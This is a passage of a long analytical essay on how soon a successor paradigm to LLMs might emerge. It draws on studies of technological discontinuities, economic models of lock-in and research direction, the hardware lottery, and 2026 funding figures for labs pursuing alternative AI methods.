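A broader study comes from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, and Byrnes cites it too. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group updated in 2020, looked for sudden jumps in 38 measures of technological progress, such as the speed of crossing the Atlantic and the power of explosives. It expressed each jump as the number of years of ordinary progress it was worth:

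jump = (new value − last value) / usual yearly progress − years since the last value

If a measure stood at 600 five years ago and usually rises by two a year, a new value of 800 represents 100 years of progress at the usual rate in only five years, or a 95-year jump. For trends that grew exponentially, the researchers compared percentage growth instead.

AI Impacts (2019) found ten events that clearly put a measure more than a century ahead of its trend. Twelve of the 38 measures, or 32%, had at least one such jump. But that share is closer to an upper limit than a typical rate, because AI Impacts looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped. It acknowledges that it had no formal procedure for choosing cases.

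Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, looks at what lay behind each of the ten. They fall roughly into three groups.

| What happened | Events |
|---|---|
| A technology in use elsewhere finally crossed the Atlantic | Two telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight, the first intercontinental missile |
| Somebody built something unusually large or powerful | The Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the George Washington Bridge, Germany's Paris Gun |
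| New science opened up a new range of performance | Nuclear weapons, a high-temperature superconductor |

The Atlantic cases are less sudden than they look. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't hold the transatlantic speed record until one could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. When that happened in 1919, years of improvement appeared in the record at once. An alternative AI method could behave similarly if it improved for years on small problems and then became good enough for general use. Someone tracking its progress could predict the jump, as Grace thinks people could have done with missiles.

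High-temperature superconductors are the best example of a breakthrough without a crash programme. Superconductors carry electricity with no resistance, but only when they are very cold. The accepted theory seemed to rule them out above about 30 kelvin (−243°C). In 1986 two researchers at IBM in Zurich found a ceramic that superconducted at around that temperature, and within a year other scientists had found a related one that worked above 90 kelvin. The second discovery raised the temperature by as much as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. Many laboratories already had the equipment to make and test such materials, so they could build on the first discovery immediately. Big AI labs would have the same advantage after a surprising discovery. But adoption can still be slow. The new superconductors were brittle, and engineers spent decades turning them into practical wire.

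Single features of a product, such as a ship's size, had an average of 4.6 jumps of at least ten years' progress each, compared with 0.7 for other measures, though this count includes less certain cases. Nuclear weapons released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier explosives, but the study found no clear sign that they were cheaper for the same destructive power. This is a good reason for caution when a new AI method is much better in one respect, such as speed.

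A new paradigm also doesn't have to cause a sudden jump in performance. AI Impacts found that AlexNet was less than ten years ahead of the trend in image recognition, although the group had only two years of earlier contest results for comparison. The study measures these jumps, so its results don't show how often one method replaces another.

Korzekwa (2022) finds in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* that the first version of a major invention is usually almost useless, and then it improves quickly. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because wartime secrecy and the shortage of material led the Manhattan Project to make its first device practical. Korzekwa also finds that experts tend to disagree about what will work until somebody demonstrates it. For example, few of the researchers racing to build the first laser expected the winning design to succeed. Korzekwa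 hasn't tested these patterns systematically and thinks there is about a 50% chance that at least one is mostly wrong. If the pattern about experts is right, their disagreement over what will replace LLMs is weak evidence of how far away a replacement is.

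## Economic research on money and the choice of research direction

General Groves could back several routes to the atomic bomb because he controlled the whole budget. In AI, thousands of investors, companies and researchers decide separately what to work on. Economists have studied whether decisions like these leave good alternatives unexplored. Some have built mathematical models of how a field settles on one method. Others have measured, mostly in publicly funded medical research, the effects of spending more on science or trying to change its direction.

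### How a field gets locked in

Methods often improve as more people use them, because engineers learn from experience and other companies make tools for them. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how this can lead to lock-in, where a method stays dominant because of the experience and tools built up around it, even if a better one exists. In Arthur's model, users arrive one at a time and choose whichever method is better for them at that moment.

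Suppose half the users value method A at 10 and method B at 8, and the other half the reverse. Each earlier user of a method adds one to its value. At first, people choose the method they prefer. But once A leads by more than two users, even people who prefer B get more value from A, so everyone picks A from then on.

Because users arrive in random order, A's lead goes up and down at random until one method is three users ahead. If people follow their own taste when the two methods are equally attractive, reaching that lead takes nine users on average. Each method starts with an even chance of winning, but if the first user chooses A, A's chance rises to two-thirds.

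Now suppose A has 20 users when somebody invents method C, which everyone values at 15. A is worth 28 or 30 to the next user, so nobody picks C without a subsidy. If we assume for simplicity that all new users value A at 10, the first user of C needs a subsidy of just over 15, the second just over 14, and so on. After about 15 users and a total subsidy of about 120, C can compete without help.

But the subsidy would be a mistake. Both methods gain one from each new user, so A's head start never shrinks, and each person who switches to C gets 15 less than if everyone had stayed with A. C would have been the better choice at the beginning, but it comes too late. The subsidy would be worthwhile if C improved faster. If each user added two to its value, C would need only eight subsidised users, at a cost of about 64, and the later gains would make up for the early losses by the 31st user. The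 case for backing a rival to LLMs therefore depends less on how good it is today than on how fast it would improve if people worked on it, which the scaling experiments are also meant to measure.

*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version of the paper, notes that small subsidies to a method that has already lost have no effect, while large ones can drive out the leader, so it is much better to act before one method gets ahead. Lock-in can also fail if the benefits of experience level off, and both methods may then survive. A rival to LLMs would therefore have a better chance if LLMs stopped improving.

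Arthur's historical examples are less convincing than his mathematics. One is the petrol car, which gained a decisive edge over steam between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better. Another is the QWERTY keyboard, designed in the 1870s to stop typewriters from jamming. Economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis later disputed the evidence that a rival layout was much faster. It is hard to prove that a losing method would have been better, because nobody has spent decades improving it.

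The model also leaves out two things that matter in AI. Its users never switch, whereas AI customers can often change models in minutes. It assumes that nobody owns the methods, so nobody can accept losses to win early users. Venture investors routinely accept such losses, which amounts to paying the subsidy in the example. Lock-in to the transformer is more likely among developers, whose chips, software and skills are suited to it, than among customers.

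### Why companies may neglect alternatives

A company that develops a successor to the LLM before anyone needs it may not profit from it. Daron Acemoglu's *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011) models researchers who can improve either the technology people use now or an alternative that people will switch to at some unknown later date. Each improvement builds on the last, but only the company with the latest improvement makes money from it.

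Suppose an improvement to the current technology is worth 50 immediately, while an improvement to the alternative will be worth 100 after the switch. In any year, a rival is twice as likely to overtake the second improvement as people are to switch. There is then only a one in three chance that the company still has the best version when the switch comes, so it expects to earn 33 and works on the current technology. Society would prefer the alternative, because it still benefits from the work after a rival builds on it. (Waiting also has a cost, which would reduce both the 33 and the 100.)

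Acemoglu suggests that diversity among researchers can partly make up for this, because some people follow their own interests or beliefs even when other work would be more profitable. This seems to describe the people who kept working on neural networks through the 1990s.

The argument fits AI fairly well. Ideas spread quickly, and DeepSeek copied OpenAI's reasoning method within months. If a small lab demonstrates a better method, a frontier lab with far more compute may copy it just as quickly. But founders and early investors can sell shares long before a method earns anything, so they may fund an alternative that a company relying on future profits would reject.

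### Crowding into popular areas

In Acemoglu's model, companies neglect alternatives because they can't keep the full benefit of their work. Hopenhayn and Squintani's *On the Direction of Innovation* (2021) shows that researchers can crowd into the same areas even when inventors receive the full value of their inventions.

Their simplest case has two researchers and two problems. A researcher working alone on either problem has a 3/8 chance of solving it, and two working on the same problem have a 1/2 chance between them. Suppose one problem is worth 10 and the other 6. If both researchers choose the more valuable problem, each can expect to earn 2.5, half of 10 × 1/2. Switching to the other problem would earn only 6 × 3/8, or 2.25, so neither switches. Their combined expected earnings are therefore 5, although they would be 6 if the two worked on different problems.

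This happens because half of the second researcher's expected earnings from the more valuable problem would otherwise have gone to the first. Hopenhayn and Squintani add two further causes that matter over time. When somebody solves a popular problem, everyone else working on it has to pay the cost of moving to a new one. Companies also ignore that a valuable problem they leave alone now will still be there later.

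The size of the loss is very uncertain. In a version of the model where researchers never move to a new problem, the best allocation is worth at most about 20% more than the market's. In another version, where researchers move on and new problems keep arriving, the market achieves only 28% of the possible value if moving costs $1 million, and 17% as that cost approaches zero. Hopenhayn and Squintani call these back-of-the-envelope calculations, and the 28% and 17% figures rely on old estimates of what patents are worth.

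In this model, the market solves popular problems too soon. If LLMs are the popular problem, crowding into them delays their successor. But if a rival starts to look like the best opportunity, researchers should rush into it, and it should mature faster than an ideal planner would want, although some of their effort would be wasted on duplicate work.

The model may not describe AI well. It treats a problem as finished once somebody solves it, while each advance in LLMs tends to create more things to improve. Hopenhayn and Squintani acknowledge that their results could change if solving one good problem led to others. Concentration matters too, because a single employer of both researchers in the example would have them work on different problems. A few large labs could therefore in principle explore more widely than many small ones, but only if they aren't all afraid of falling behind one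 another on LLMs.

Companies that are racing each other may also choose easy projects over valuable ones, according to *The direction of innovation* (Bryan and Lemus, 2017). To correct this, a government would have to take account of inventions that people could have made but didn't, which patents and prizes don't do. That would be very difficult in AI, since nobody knows which paradigms the field has missed.

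### The hardware lottery

In computing, an idea can succeed because it suits existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker (2020) calls this the hardware lottery in a paper titled *The Hardware Lottery*.

Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Researchers had most of the necessary ideas by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors work through instructions largely in sequence and are slow at the huge numbers of multiplications a network needs. Graphics chips, which companies developed for video games and films, turned out to be much better at this. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another group repeated the task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

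Hooker thinks unsuitable hardware largely explains why the field took three decades to accept deep neural networks. The history of AlexNet suggests that hardware mattered somewhat less, because researchers also lacked training know-how and labelled images.

Since then, companies have designed AI chips around matrix multiplication, the main operation in current neural networks, which puts methods that use other operations at a disadvantage. Capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on AI chips, according to a 2019 paper that Hooker cites. A method that runs at a tenth of a chip's normal speed has the tenfold handicap from the scaling example, which only a far larger experiment could overcome. Caps ​ule networks might have failed on better hardware too, but few people could afford to test this.

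According to Hooker's figures, a new chip typically took two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop. That is now a small sum for an AI company, but the development time is harder to reduce. Hardware made from new materials takes ten to twenty years. Chip makers also need a use that will last more than three years, so they mostly design for methods that already have customers.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion, even if diffusion is better in the long run. But it also points out that this hardware lottery can speed up progress by concentrating work on methods that already run well on current chips.

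Most text diffusion models are transformers, so text diffusion isn't a very good example of a method held back by current hardware. State-space models and world models also rely heavily on matrix multiplication. At first glance, current chips don't seem to be holding back the leading candidates for a new paradigm much.

Those candidates may lead partly because they suit the chips. Mamba-2, a state-space model from 2024, is a simplified version of Mamba that lets chips do most of the computation as matrix multiplications. Its main layer runs two to eight times as fast as the original's. A method that nobody could adapt in this way might have disappeared unnoticed.

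Researchers can also influence the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they develop methods for chips that don't exist yet, which would help create a market for those chips. This approach is realistic for a modest change, such as skipping calculations that involve zeros, because the change would make existing products cheaper. It is much less likely to work for brain-like hardware, which has few customers.

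### What it costs to change a scientist's direction

In the crowding model, researchers go wherever they expect the highest reward. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) measures how easily money can change what they work on. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) usually lets scientists propose their own topics, but it also offers some grants for topics it has chosen. Myers studied which scientists applied for these targeted grants and how different the topics were from their earlier work, accounting for the fact that scientists are less likely to apply if they expect strong competition.

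According to the abstract of Myers's earlier working paper (reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science*, 2018), a funder has to offer four times as much money, or an extra $1 million a year, to move a scientist's work by one standard deviation. That means raising a grant from about $330,000 a year to $1.3 million for what Myers calls "a qualitatively small difference". Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, adds that changing a scientist's direction for a long period may cost more than funders expect.

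In the published paper, Myers also finds large switching costs, but estimates that targeted grants may more than make up for the extra expense because more productive scientists tend to pursue them.

These results suggest that researchers do not rush from one popular problem to another. Areas probably become crowded mainly because students and other newcomers join them, since people without an established specialism have less to give up. If so, even a very well-funded change of direction in AI might take a few years, while new people learn the field.

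Switching research direction is also harder when the new method is less like the old one. An LLM engineer who moves to text diffusion can keep using most of the same skills and software, but one who moves to the kind of neuroscience that interests Steven Byrnes would have to learn a different subject.

Investors in alternative labs may face a much easier task than the NIH. They don't have to persuade anyone to change direction if they can find people who already want to work on something else but lack the money. Funding them could have a large effect at a small cost. But there are only so many of these people, and once they all have funding, investors have to persuade others to switch, at a cost closer to Myers's estimates.

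### When the money arrives quickly

The NIH also provides the best-known test of a sudden increase in research funding. Congress doubled its budget between 1998 and 2003, from about $14 billion to $27 billion, and then almost stopped increasing it. During the doubling, universities built laboratories and hired many young researchers, often on short-term grants. The success rate for research grant applications fell from about a third around 2000 to about a fifth in 2006.

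Part of this fall was predictable. Suppose a funder makes four-year grants, and its budget grows by 15% a year for five years and then stays flat. If the budget started at 100, the funder has 66 in the fifth year for the first-year costs of new grants. A year later it has only 42, because the rest of the budget is committed to earlier grants. New grants fall by 36% even though nobody has cut the budget, just when more scientists than ever are applying for them.

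*Be Careful What You Wish For*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, concludes that the doubling didn't seem to lead to a dramatic increase in high-quality research and made some existing problems worse, especially for younger scientists. Richard Freeman and John Van Reenen studied the doubling to see what might happen if Congress did the same for the physical sciences. According to a summary of their paper by SSTI, a US organisation that follows innovation policy, they argue that a rapid increase does substantially less good than a steady, long-term one.

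The doubling of the NIH budget is weaker evidence than Myers's, because nobody knows how much the same scientists would have discovered without it. Medical discoveries can also take decades to show their value. Still, the problems after 2003 are well documented and follow naturally from the way the NIH spends its money.

Higher spending can also go into salaries. *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (Goolsbee, 1998) uses a large US household survey to compare scientists' pay with government research spending. Scientists take years to train, so in the short term a bigger budget mostly leads employers to compete for the same people. Goolsbee found that pay rose significantly, especially for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work was closely tied to defence. As the column *rerouting the pork barrel* points out, mining, civil, industrial and chemical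 engineers had little to do with defence and didn't get the same raises. This makes it more likely that defence spending caused the increase.

Goolsbee estimates that studies that ignore increases in researchers' pay may overstate the effect of research spending by 30 to 50%. For example, if a budget grows by 10% and pay rises by 3%, the money buys only about 7% more research. Employers who got no government money also had to pay more, so they could afford fewer researchers.

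A boom in LLMs can affect work on alternatives in the same way. When frontier labs raise their offers, universities and small companies have to spend more to keep the same staff. This would slow the search for a new paradigm even if its funding weren't cut. The effect should be strongest for experiments with toy models, where pay is most of the cost. In a lab that spends a third of its budget on pay and most of the rest on compute, a 30% raise increases costs by only 10%.

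### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Factors other than money also keep people in an established area. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) compared the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died prematurely with similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. Premature deaths are useful for this comparison because they rarely have anything to do with how promising a subfield is.

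After a star scientist died, former collaborators published far fewer articles in the subfield, while Azoulay and colleagues estimate that other researchers published 8.6% more on average. The additional articles were unusually likely to become highly cited, and many were by researchers new to the subfield. These newcomers mostly entered subfields where they could expect a less hostile reception.

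Arthur's model can't explain this effect. The death of one scientist barely changes a field's equipment or the number of people who know its methods, so the newcomers must have stayed away for other reasons. Some of what looks like technical lock-in may occur because researchers don't want to challenge a respected leader or don't expect that leader's colleagues to support them.

The effect is fairly small, though, and most of the new work was probably far from a change of paradigm. AI differs from these subfields because no single person is identified with the transformer, and several of its inventors now run or work for competing companies. Prominent AI researchers also sometimes leave the mainstream, as Yann LeCun has. Their departure may help an alternative more than a death would, because they can bring their reputation and some of their colleagues to it.

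### Research that keeps getting harder

Even when money does pay for more research, each year of work may achieve less than it used to. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020) measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They used a simple definition:

research productivity = rate of progress / number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the pay of highly skilled workers, which removes the salary effect that Goolsbee found. The number of transistors on a computer chip kept doubling about every two years from the early 1970s, but by 2014 this took 18 times as many researchers, so research productivity fell by about 7% a year. The paper also found that research productivity declined in agriculture and medicine, and that it halved about every 13 years in the US economy as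 a whole.

The last column applies the figure for chips to the earlier estimates of how long a transformer-sized change will take. It assumes that one person's work on alternatives achieves 7% less each year.

| Growth in work on alternatives | Median wait if productivity is constant | Median wait if productivity falls 7% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30% a year | 2.5 years | 3.2 years |
| 10% a year | 4.8 years | 7.5 years |
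| None | 9 years | 35 years |

Falling productivity makes little difference to the expected wait if work on alternatives is growing as fast as the AI boom suggests, but the wait becomes very long if that work is stagnant. These figures have the same weaknesses as the original ones, but they show that the wait depends heavily on whether the new money reaches people looking for alternatives.

The rate for chips may also be too pessimistic. Chip makers spent those decades improving one technology, and they had probably used up the easiest improvements. A new approach may start with many easy improvements still available, as the transformer did. That would help a successor to the transformer mature quickly, but it wouldn't necessarily make one easier to find. Bloom and colleagues measured steady improvement in crop yields and transistor counts, among other things, and no comparable data series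 exists for the discovery of new paradigms.

### From public grants to AI companies

Many of these findings are about scientists who apply for grants and largely choose their own work, whereas a company can move its employees to another project. If a frontier lab decided that world models were the future, it could assign hundreds of people to them within weeks, without paying each of them an extra $1 million a year. The main downside would be slower progress on its LLMs. Some people would leave for rivals that let them continue their old work, but a large lab should still be able to change direction much faster than the NIH can.

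A venture fund usually has to return money to its backers after about ten years, which is enough time to develop a method that somebody has already found. Venture funding is poorly suited to the kind of work CIFAR supported from 2004, when nobody could say how long neural networks would take to become competitive. Public grants have a clearer advantage at that stage, although public funders can miss good ideas too, as Katalin Karikó's struggle to win grants shows.

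The lesson of the NIH doubling probably applies more strongly to AI, because private investment can fall much faster than a government budget. Scott Alexander expects labs to turn to alternatives if LLMs stop improving. But a stall could also frighten investors who don't distinguish carefully between kinds of AI companies. Labs working on alternatives might then have to cut staff just when the field most needed their work. The frontier labs would still have computers and some revenue, but they might have to look for a replacement for LLMs with smaller budgets.

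## Where AI money goes now and what the alternative labs have produced

How soon someone finds a successor to the LLM depends partly on how much AI funding reaches people looking for one. In 2026, the independent labs with a clear alternative received roughly 2% of private AI funding. Because the total is so large, that is enough for several of them to run experiments on the scale of the largest LLMs.

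### Two flows of money

The biggest spenders on AI are companies that were already rich. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $376 billion on capital investments in 2025 and $497 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, according to totals that AIAIAI.FYI's *How much money is going into AI* compiles from their filings. Some of this spending is not for AI, but the filings don't separate AI data centres from others.

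Most of this money buys land, electricity and chips that can run almost any neural network, so a new paradigm that suited those chips could use much of what the companies have built.

The other flow is private investment in startups. Crunchbase, a company that tracks startup funding, counted $211 billion for AI in 2025 and about $488 billion in the first three quarters of 2026.

| Quarter of 2026 | Private AI funding | AI's share of all venture funding | Rounds of $1 billion or more, in any industry |
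|---|---|---|---|
| First | $242 billion | 81% | 14 |
| Second | About $144 billion | More than 70% | 16 |
| Third | $102 billion | 64% | 27 |

The second-quarter figure is AIAIAI.FYI's estimate, because Crunchbase gave only a rough share. Adding the two flows together would be wrong, because AI startups spend much of what they raise on renting the big companies' data centres, and the big companies also invest in the startups.

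KPMG's *Venture Pulse* (2026) lists first-quarter rounds of $122 billion for OpenAI, $30 billion for Anthropic and $20 billion for xAI, and describes all three as focused on LLMs. Together they took about 70% of the quarter's private AI funding. Crunchbase's count, reproduced in CryptoRank's *Q1 2026 Shatters Venture Funding Records* (2026), is almost the same. Total venture funding for the first half of the year was a record $510 billion (Riley, 2026, *Global venture funding hits record $510B in first half*), and AI took about three-quarters of it.

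The money had spread out somewhat by the third quarter. International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) reports that half of all the capital went to companies founded since 2022. That doesn't necessarily mean the money funded a wider range of methods. Eight companies each raised $3 billion or more that quarter, and the two most common kinds among them were frontier labs and data-centre builders.

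### Did research narrow as the money arrived?

Investors can favour one method without researchers abandoning the others. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022) tried to measure what researchers were working on. They took 1.84 million papers from a large online preprint archive, dating up to August 2020, and picked out the ones about AI. A program sorted the words in the abstracts into 750 topics, and they dropped 193 that were too general or too hard to interpret.

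They measured diversity in three ways. The most informative is the Rao–Stirling index, which in its basic form is

D = Σ p_i · p_j · d_ij

where p_i is topic i's share of the research and d_ij is the distance between topics i and j, which is large if they rarely appear in the same paper. The sum covers every pair of different topics, in both orders. A field that splits evenly between two unrelated topics, with a distance of 1, scores 0.5. If one topic grows to 90%, the score falls to 0.18. An even split between two similar topics, with a distance of 0.2, scores only 0.1. The second measure considers how evenly the papers are spread and ignores distance. The third considers distance and ignores the number of papers, so a few eccentric ones can keep it high.

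By the first two measures, AI research became much more diverse after 2012 and then stopped diversifying around 2017. The third measure mostly levelled off earlier. Diversity did not clearly decline, although it did fall in some of the checks that Klinger and colleagues ran with other methods. Research shifted from topics linked to symbolic AI towards computer vision and language.

Klinger and colleagues also blame companies, but the evidence is mixed. In random samples of 1,000 papers, research involving companies was less diverse by every measure. But when they compared 188 organisations and allowed for how much each one published, the result was much weaker. The t-values show a gap clearly different from zero in only five of the 18 versions of this comparison they report. The least diverse organisations included Google and Microsoft, but also MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon.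 Leading university groups may have been following the same fashions as companies, or competing for the same results.

Two things limit what the levelling-off shows. First, the topics include uses of AI, such as reading medical scans, as well as methods, so the field could look diverse even if everyone used the same network. Second, the index measures shares of a fast-growing field. About 60% of the AI papers in the collection appeared after 2018, so a topic with a constant share was getting far more attention than before. The amount of work on alternatives matters more than its share for estimating when a breakthrough will come.

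The data end about three months after the GPT-3 paper, so they miss the LLM boom. Newer counts tend to cover who builds models rather than which ideas the models use. Stanford's AI Index found that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% a year earlier. This suggests that universities have lost influence over large models, but companies can also build models based on unusual ideas.

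### What the insiders say

Llion Jones, who helped invent the transformer at Google and later co-founded Sakana AI, a research company in Tokyo, complains that AI research has narrowed. As VentureBeat reported in October 2025, he told a conference that the transformer grew out of lunchtime conversations and whiteboard scribbles, with no management pushing for a particular result. He thinks today's researchers have far more money but less freedom, because investors want returns and researchers who fear that someone else will publish first choose quick, safe projects. He said that before 2017 people kept making small improvements to recurrent networks, that the transformer made most of that work pointless, and that he worries the field is repeating the mistake.

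Ilya Sutskever, a co-author of AlexNet and former chief scientist of OpenAI, has a similar view. *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site 机器之心, summarises an interview he gave to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He said more data and compute would still help but would not easily repeat the leaps of the past decade, so the field was returning to research. He also complained that AI now had "more companies than ideas".

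Both men run companies that benefit if investors believe this. Sutskever's doubts about scaling also look weaker now. A year after the interview, Anthropic's LLM, Claude, helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Michael Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed the proof. That doesn't refute the complaint about narrowing, because a method can keep improving while a better one goes unexplored.

The frontier labs are exploring alternatives themselves, without waiting for LLMs to stall. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Diffusion, an experimental text diffusion model, and in August it showed Genie 3, a world model that generates environments a user can move around in. Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on more than a million hours of video, in June 2025. NVIDIA has trained a very large model that combines attention and state-space layers.

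Labs like OpenAI can afford a lot of work on alternatives without changing their plans. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that most of it went to experiments and unreleased models, not the final training runs of its products. Spending 5% of such a budget on alternatives would come to $250 million a year, though nobody outside the labs knows the real percentage.

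Yann LeCun's career shows why this may not be enough. He spent years developing JEPA world models at Meta, with its computing resources, but left in late 2025 to start his own lab after Meta had reorganised its AI work around LLMs. Large labs will fund a method for a long time as a side project. Jones's complaint is strongest when applied to the next step, moving hundreds of engineers and a large part of the compute to a method that isn't yet competitive.

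### The labs betting on something else

Investors have started to fund that step separately. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*, describes a growing group of startups that put research before products. The table covers five labs whose technical approaches are at least partly public.

| Lab | Founded | Money raised | Bet | Public output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | About $7 billion | A new way for models to learn, with few details | No published research in its first two years |
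| AMI Labs | Late 2025 | About $1 billion | World models | Its founder is a co-author of *LeWorldModel* |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Late 2025 | About $1 billion | Reinforcement learning from experience instead of human text | An essay its founder co-wrote before starting it |
| Flapping Airplanes | Late 2025 | $1.2 billion | Learning from less data, and getting more out of each chip | No product as of October 2026 |
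| Inception | 2024 | At least $50 million | Text diffusion | Commercial models |

Inception has the least money of these labs but the most results to show. This doesn't necessarily mean the richer labs are failing. Inception's founders could start building models right away because their method was already known, while Safe Superintelligence seems to have been looking for something new.

The alternative approaches also differ in how much of today's method they would replace. LeCun's world models typically use transformers as components but have a different training objective. That difference is enough to make them a new paradigm by the definition used here, provided they replace LLMs and don't just give robots a separate planning system. The same applies to Inception's diffusion models.

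Ineffable Intelligence could produce a new paradigm or extend the current one. Its founder, David Silver, led the work on AlphaGo at Google DeepMind. In a 2025 essay with Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, he argued that AI will soon have learned most of what human data can teach it and will then have to learn mainly from its own experience. A system that started from nothing and learned this way would be a new paradigm. But starting from an LLM is so much easier that the lab may be tempted to do that, in which case its training would be a much longer version of the reinforcement learning stage that every frontier lab already uses.

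Flapping Airplanes is the hardest lab to classify. Matching what an LLM learns with a small fraction of the text could require a new learning algorithm. But co-founder Asher Spector described the basic idea to Bloomberg as a bet that demand for AI will outpace the supply of chips and data. According to Stanciuc, the company has been writing its own version of the software that runs NVIDIA's chips, and Spector said that even 10% more performance from each chip would be "tremendously economically valuable". He is clearly right, since the four big technology companies now invest about $200 billion a quarter and a small saving on chips could be worth billions. But better chip software would help LLMs at least as much as rival approaches. A lab can justify a $6 billion valuation by making chips more efficient, without finding a new paradigm, and the pressure that Jones describes may push it toward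 that kind of work.

Other companies are borderline cases. Flourish, which Thomas Reardon runs, was reportedly raising about $500 million in May for brain-inspired AI that uses less energy. If that AI needs special hardware, Flourish will have to compete with ordinary chips, as ICOT tried and failed to do. Sakana AI has published a network called the Continuous Thought Machine, in which the timing of each unit's activity carries information, but the company also does a lot of work with ordinary LLMs. Ndea, a startup that combines deep learning with program search, is another real departure from LLMs.

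### Safe Superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has far more money than the other labs and has said the least. Sutskever founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. The company planned to release nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Investors valued it at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no product or revenue.

In July 2026 NVIDIA agreed to invest $5 billion in SSI. Evertiq's *Nvidia to invest $5B in startup, accesses its ‘closely guarded research’* (2026) reports that the deal gives SSI access to NVIDIA's newest computers, which should raise its compute by an order of magnitude. Sutskever said that SSI had research worth scaling up. In *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, 余 (2026) infers that NVIDIA must have seen important progress, since SSI gave it rare access to its work.

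That inference is reasonable but not very strong, because NVIDIA had other reasons to invest. SSI had mostly used Google's chips, and the deal moved it to NVIDIA's. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) predicts that NVIDIA will get its money back through purchases of its processors. An investor who can recover much of the cost that way doesn't need to be confident that the research will succeed.

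Rumours of a first model followed in August. Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the lab planned to release one that month. Martin Casado of the venture firm a16z, another investor, announced that he had access to what would be the year's most important release, but didn't name the developer. As of early December, SSI does not seem to have released a model publicly.

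Globes, relying on unnamed experts, describes a model that can change its own weights while it reads a document. An ordinary LLM's weights stay fixed after training. It can use a document it is given, but it holds the text only temporarily and loses it when the conversation ends. Researchers have tried for decades to build networks that keep learning, but new lessons usually overwrite old ones. The experts thought SSI had solved this problem, which would reduce the advantage of size.

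Even if the description is accurate, it doesn't establish how large the change is. A transformer that learned from text in the usual way and then kept updating itself would be an LLM with an important extra ability. 余 describes a more radical aim, replacing the learning algorithm with a basic mechanism like the brain's that has its own internal feedback. Steven Byrnes expects this kind of discovery to lead to superintelligence within two years, so it would be a good test of his forecast.

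### The alternative labs' share of AI funding

A rough sum for 2026, in billions of dollars, is

5.0 (SSI) + 1.0 (AMI) + 1.0 (Ineffable) + 1.2 (Flapping Airplanes) + 0.5 (Flourish) = 8.7

The alternative labs' total is 1.8% of the $488 billion that all AI startups raised in the first three quarters. This assumes that Flourish raised all the money it sought, and it includes a Flapping Airplanes round from October, so the true share for the period is slightly lower. OpenAI's first-quarter round was 14 times as large as the alternative labs' total.

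| Labs included | 2026 funding | Share of private AI funding |
|---|---|---|
| Without SSI | $3.7 billion | 0.8% |
| The five labs above | $8.7 billion | 1.8% |
| Plus World Labs | $9.7 billion | 2.0% |
| Plus World Labs and Prometheus | $21.7 billion | 4.4% |

The answer depends heavily on one or two companies. World Labs, run by ImageNet creator Fei-Fei Li, raised about $1 billion to develop models that generate three-dimensional scenes. Prometheus, a startup led by Jeff Bezos, had raised $12 billion by June, according to KPMG. It is applying AI to engineering and manufacturing rather than developing a new method, so the last row probably overstates funding for alternatives. But none of the rows include work on alternatives inside frontier labs or universities.

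The trend in these labs' funding is clearer than its exact level. Of the five labs in the sum, only SSI raised a large amount in 2025. Its $2 billion was about 1% of that year's private AI funding. The group's funding has therefore roughly quadrupled in a year, and its share of private AI funding has nearly doubled. If research effort grew at roughly this rate, the estimates based on past breakthroughs would imply a short wait for the next one, as in the upper rows of the earlier table.

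Research effort has probably grown much more slowly than funding. SSI had hired just over 50 people by August, according to Globes, and had raised almost $140 million per employee. It can't turn that money into proportionally more insight. The other labs raised most of their money in 2026, so they can't have spent much of it yet.

This money does buy compute for demonstrations. At Magic's price, a lab with $1 billion could in principle pay for four runs of 10^26 FLOP, and NVIDIA's investment in SSI would cover twenty. In practice, the labs also need money for staff and smaller experiments, and software for an unfamiliar method would waste some of the compute. But if one of these labs had a good idea, it wouldn't have to wait years for the money to test it properly.

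The investors could shorten the last stage too. Alphabet and NVIDIA both own part of SSI and have backed Flapping Airplanes, Alphabet through its venture arm GV. If either lab demonstrates something important, two companies with enormous computing resources will probably hear about it early. That would help the method mature quickly, although the lab that discovered it might not be the one that profits. Even without inside information, DeepSeek needed only about four months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model.

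### What would count as success

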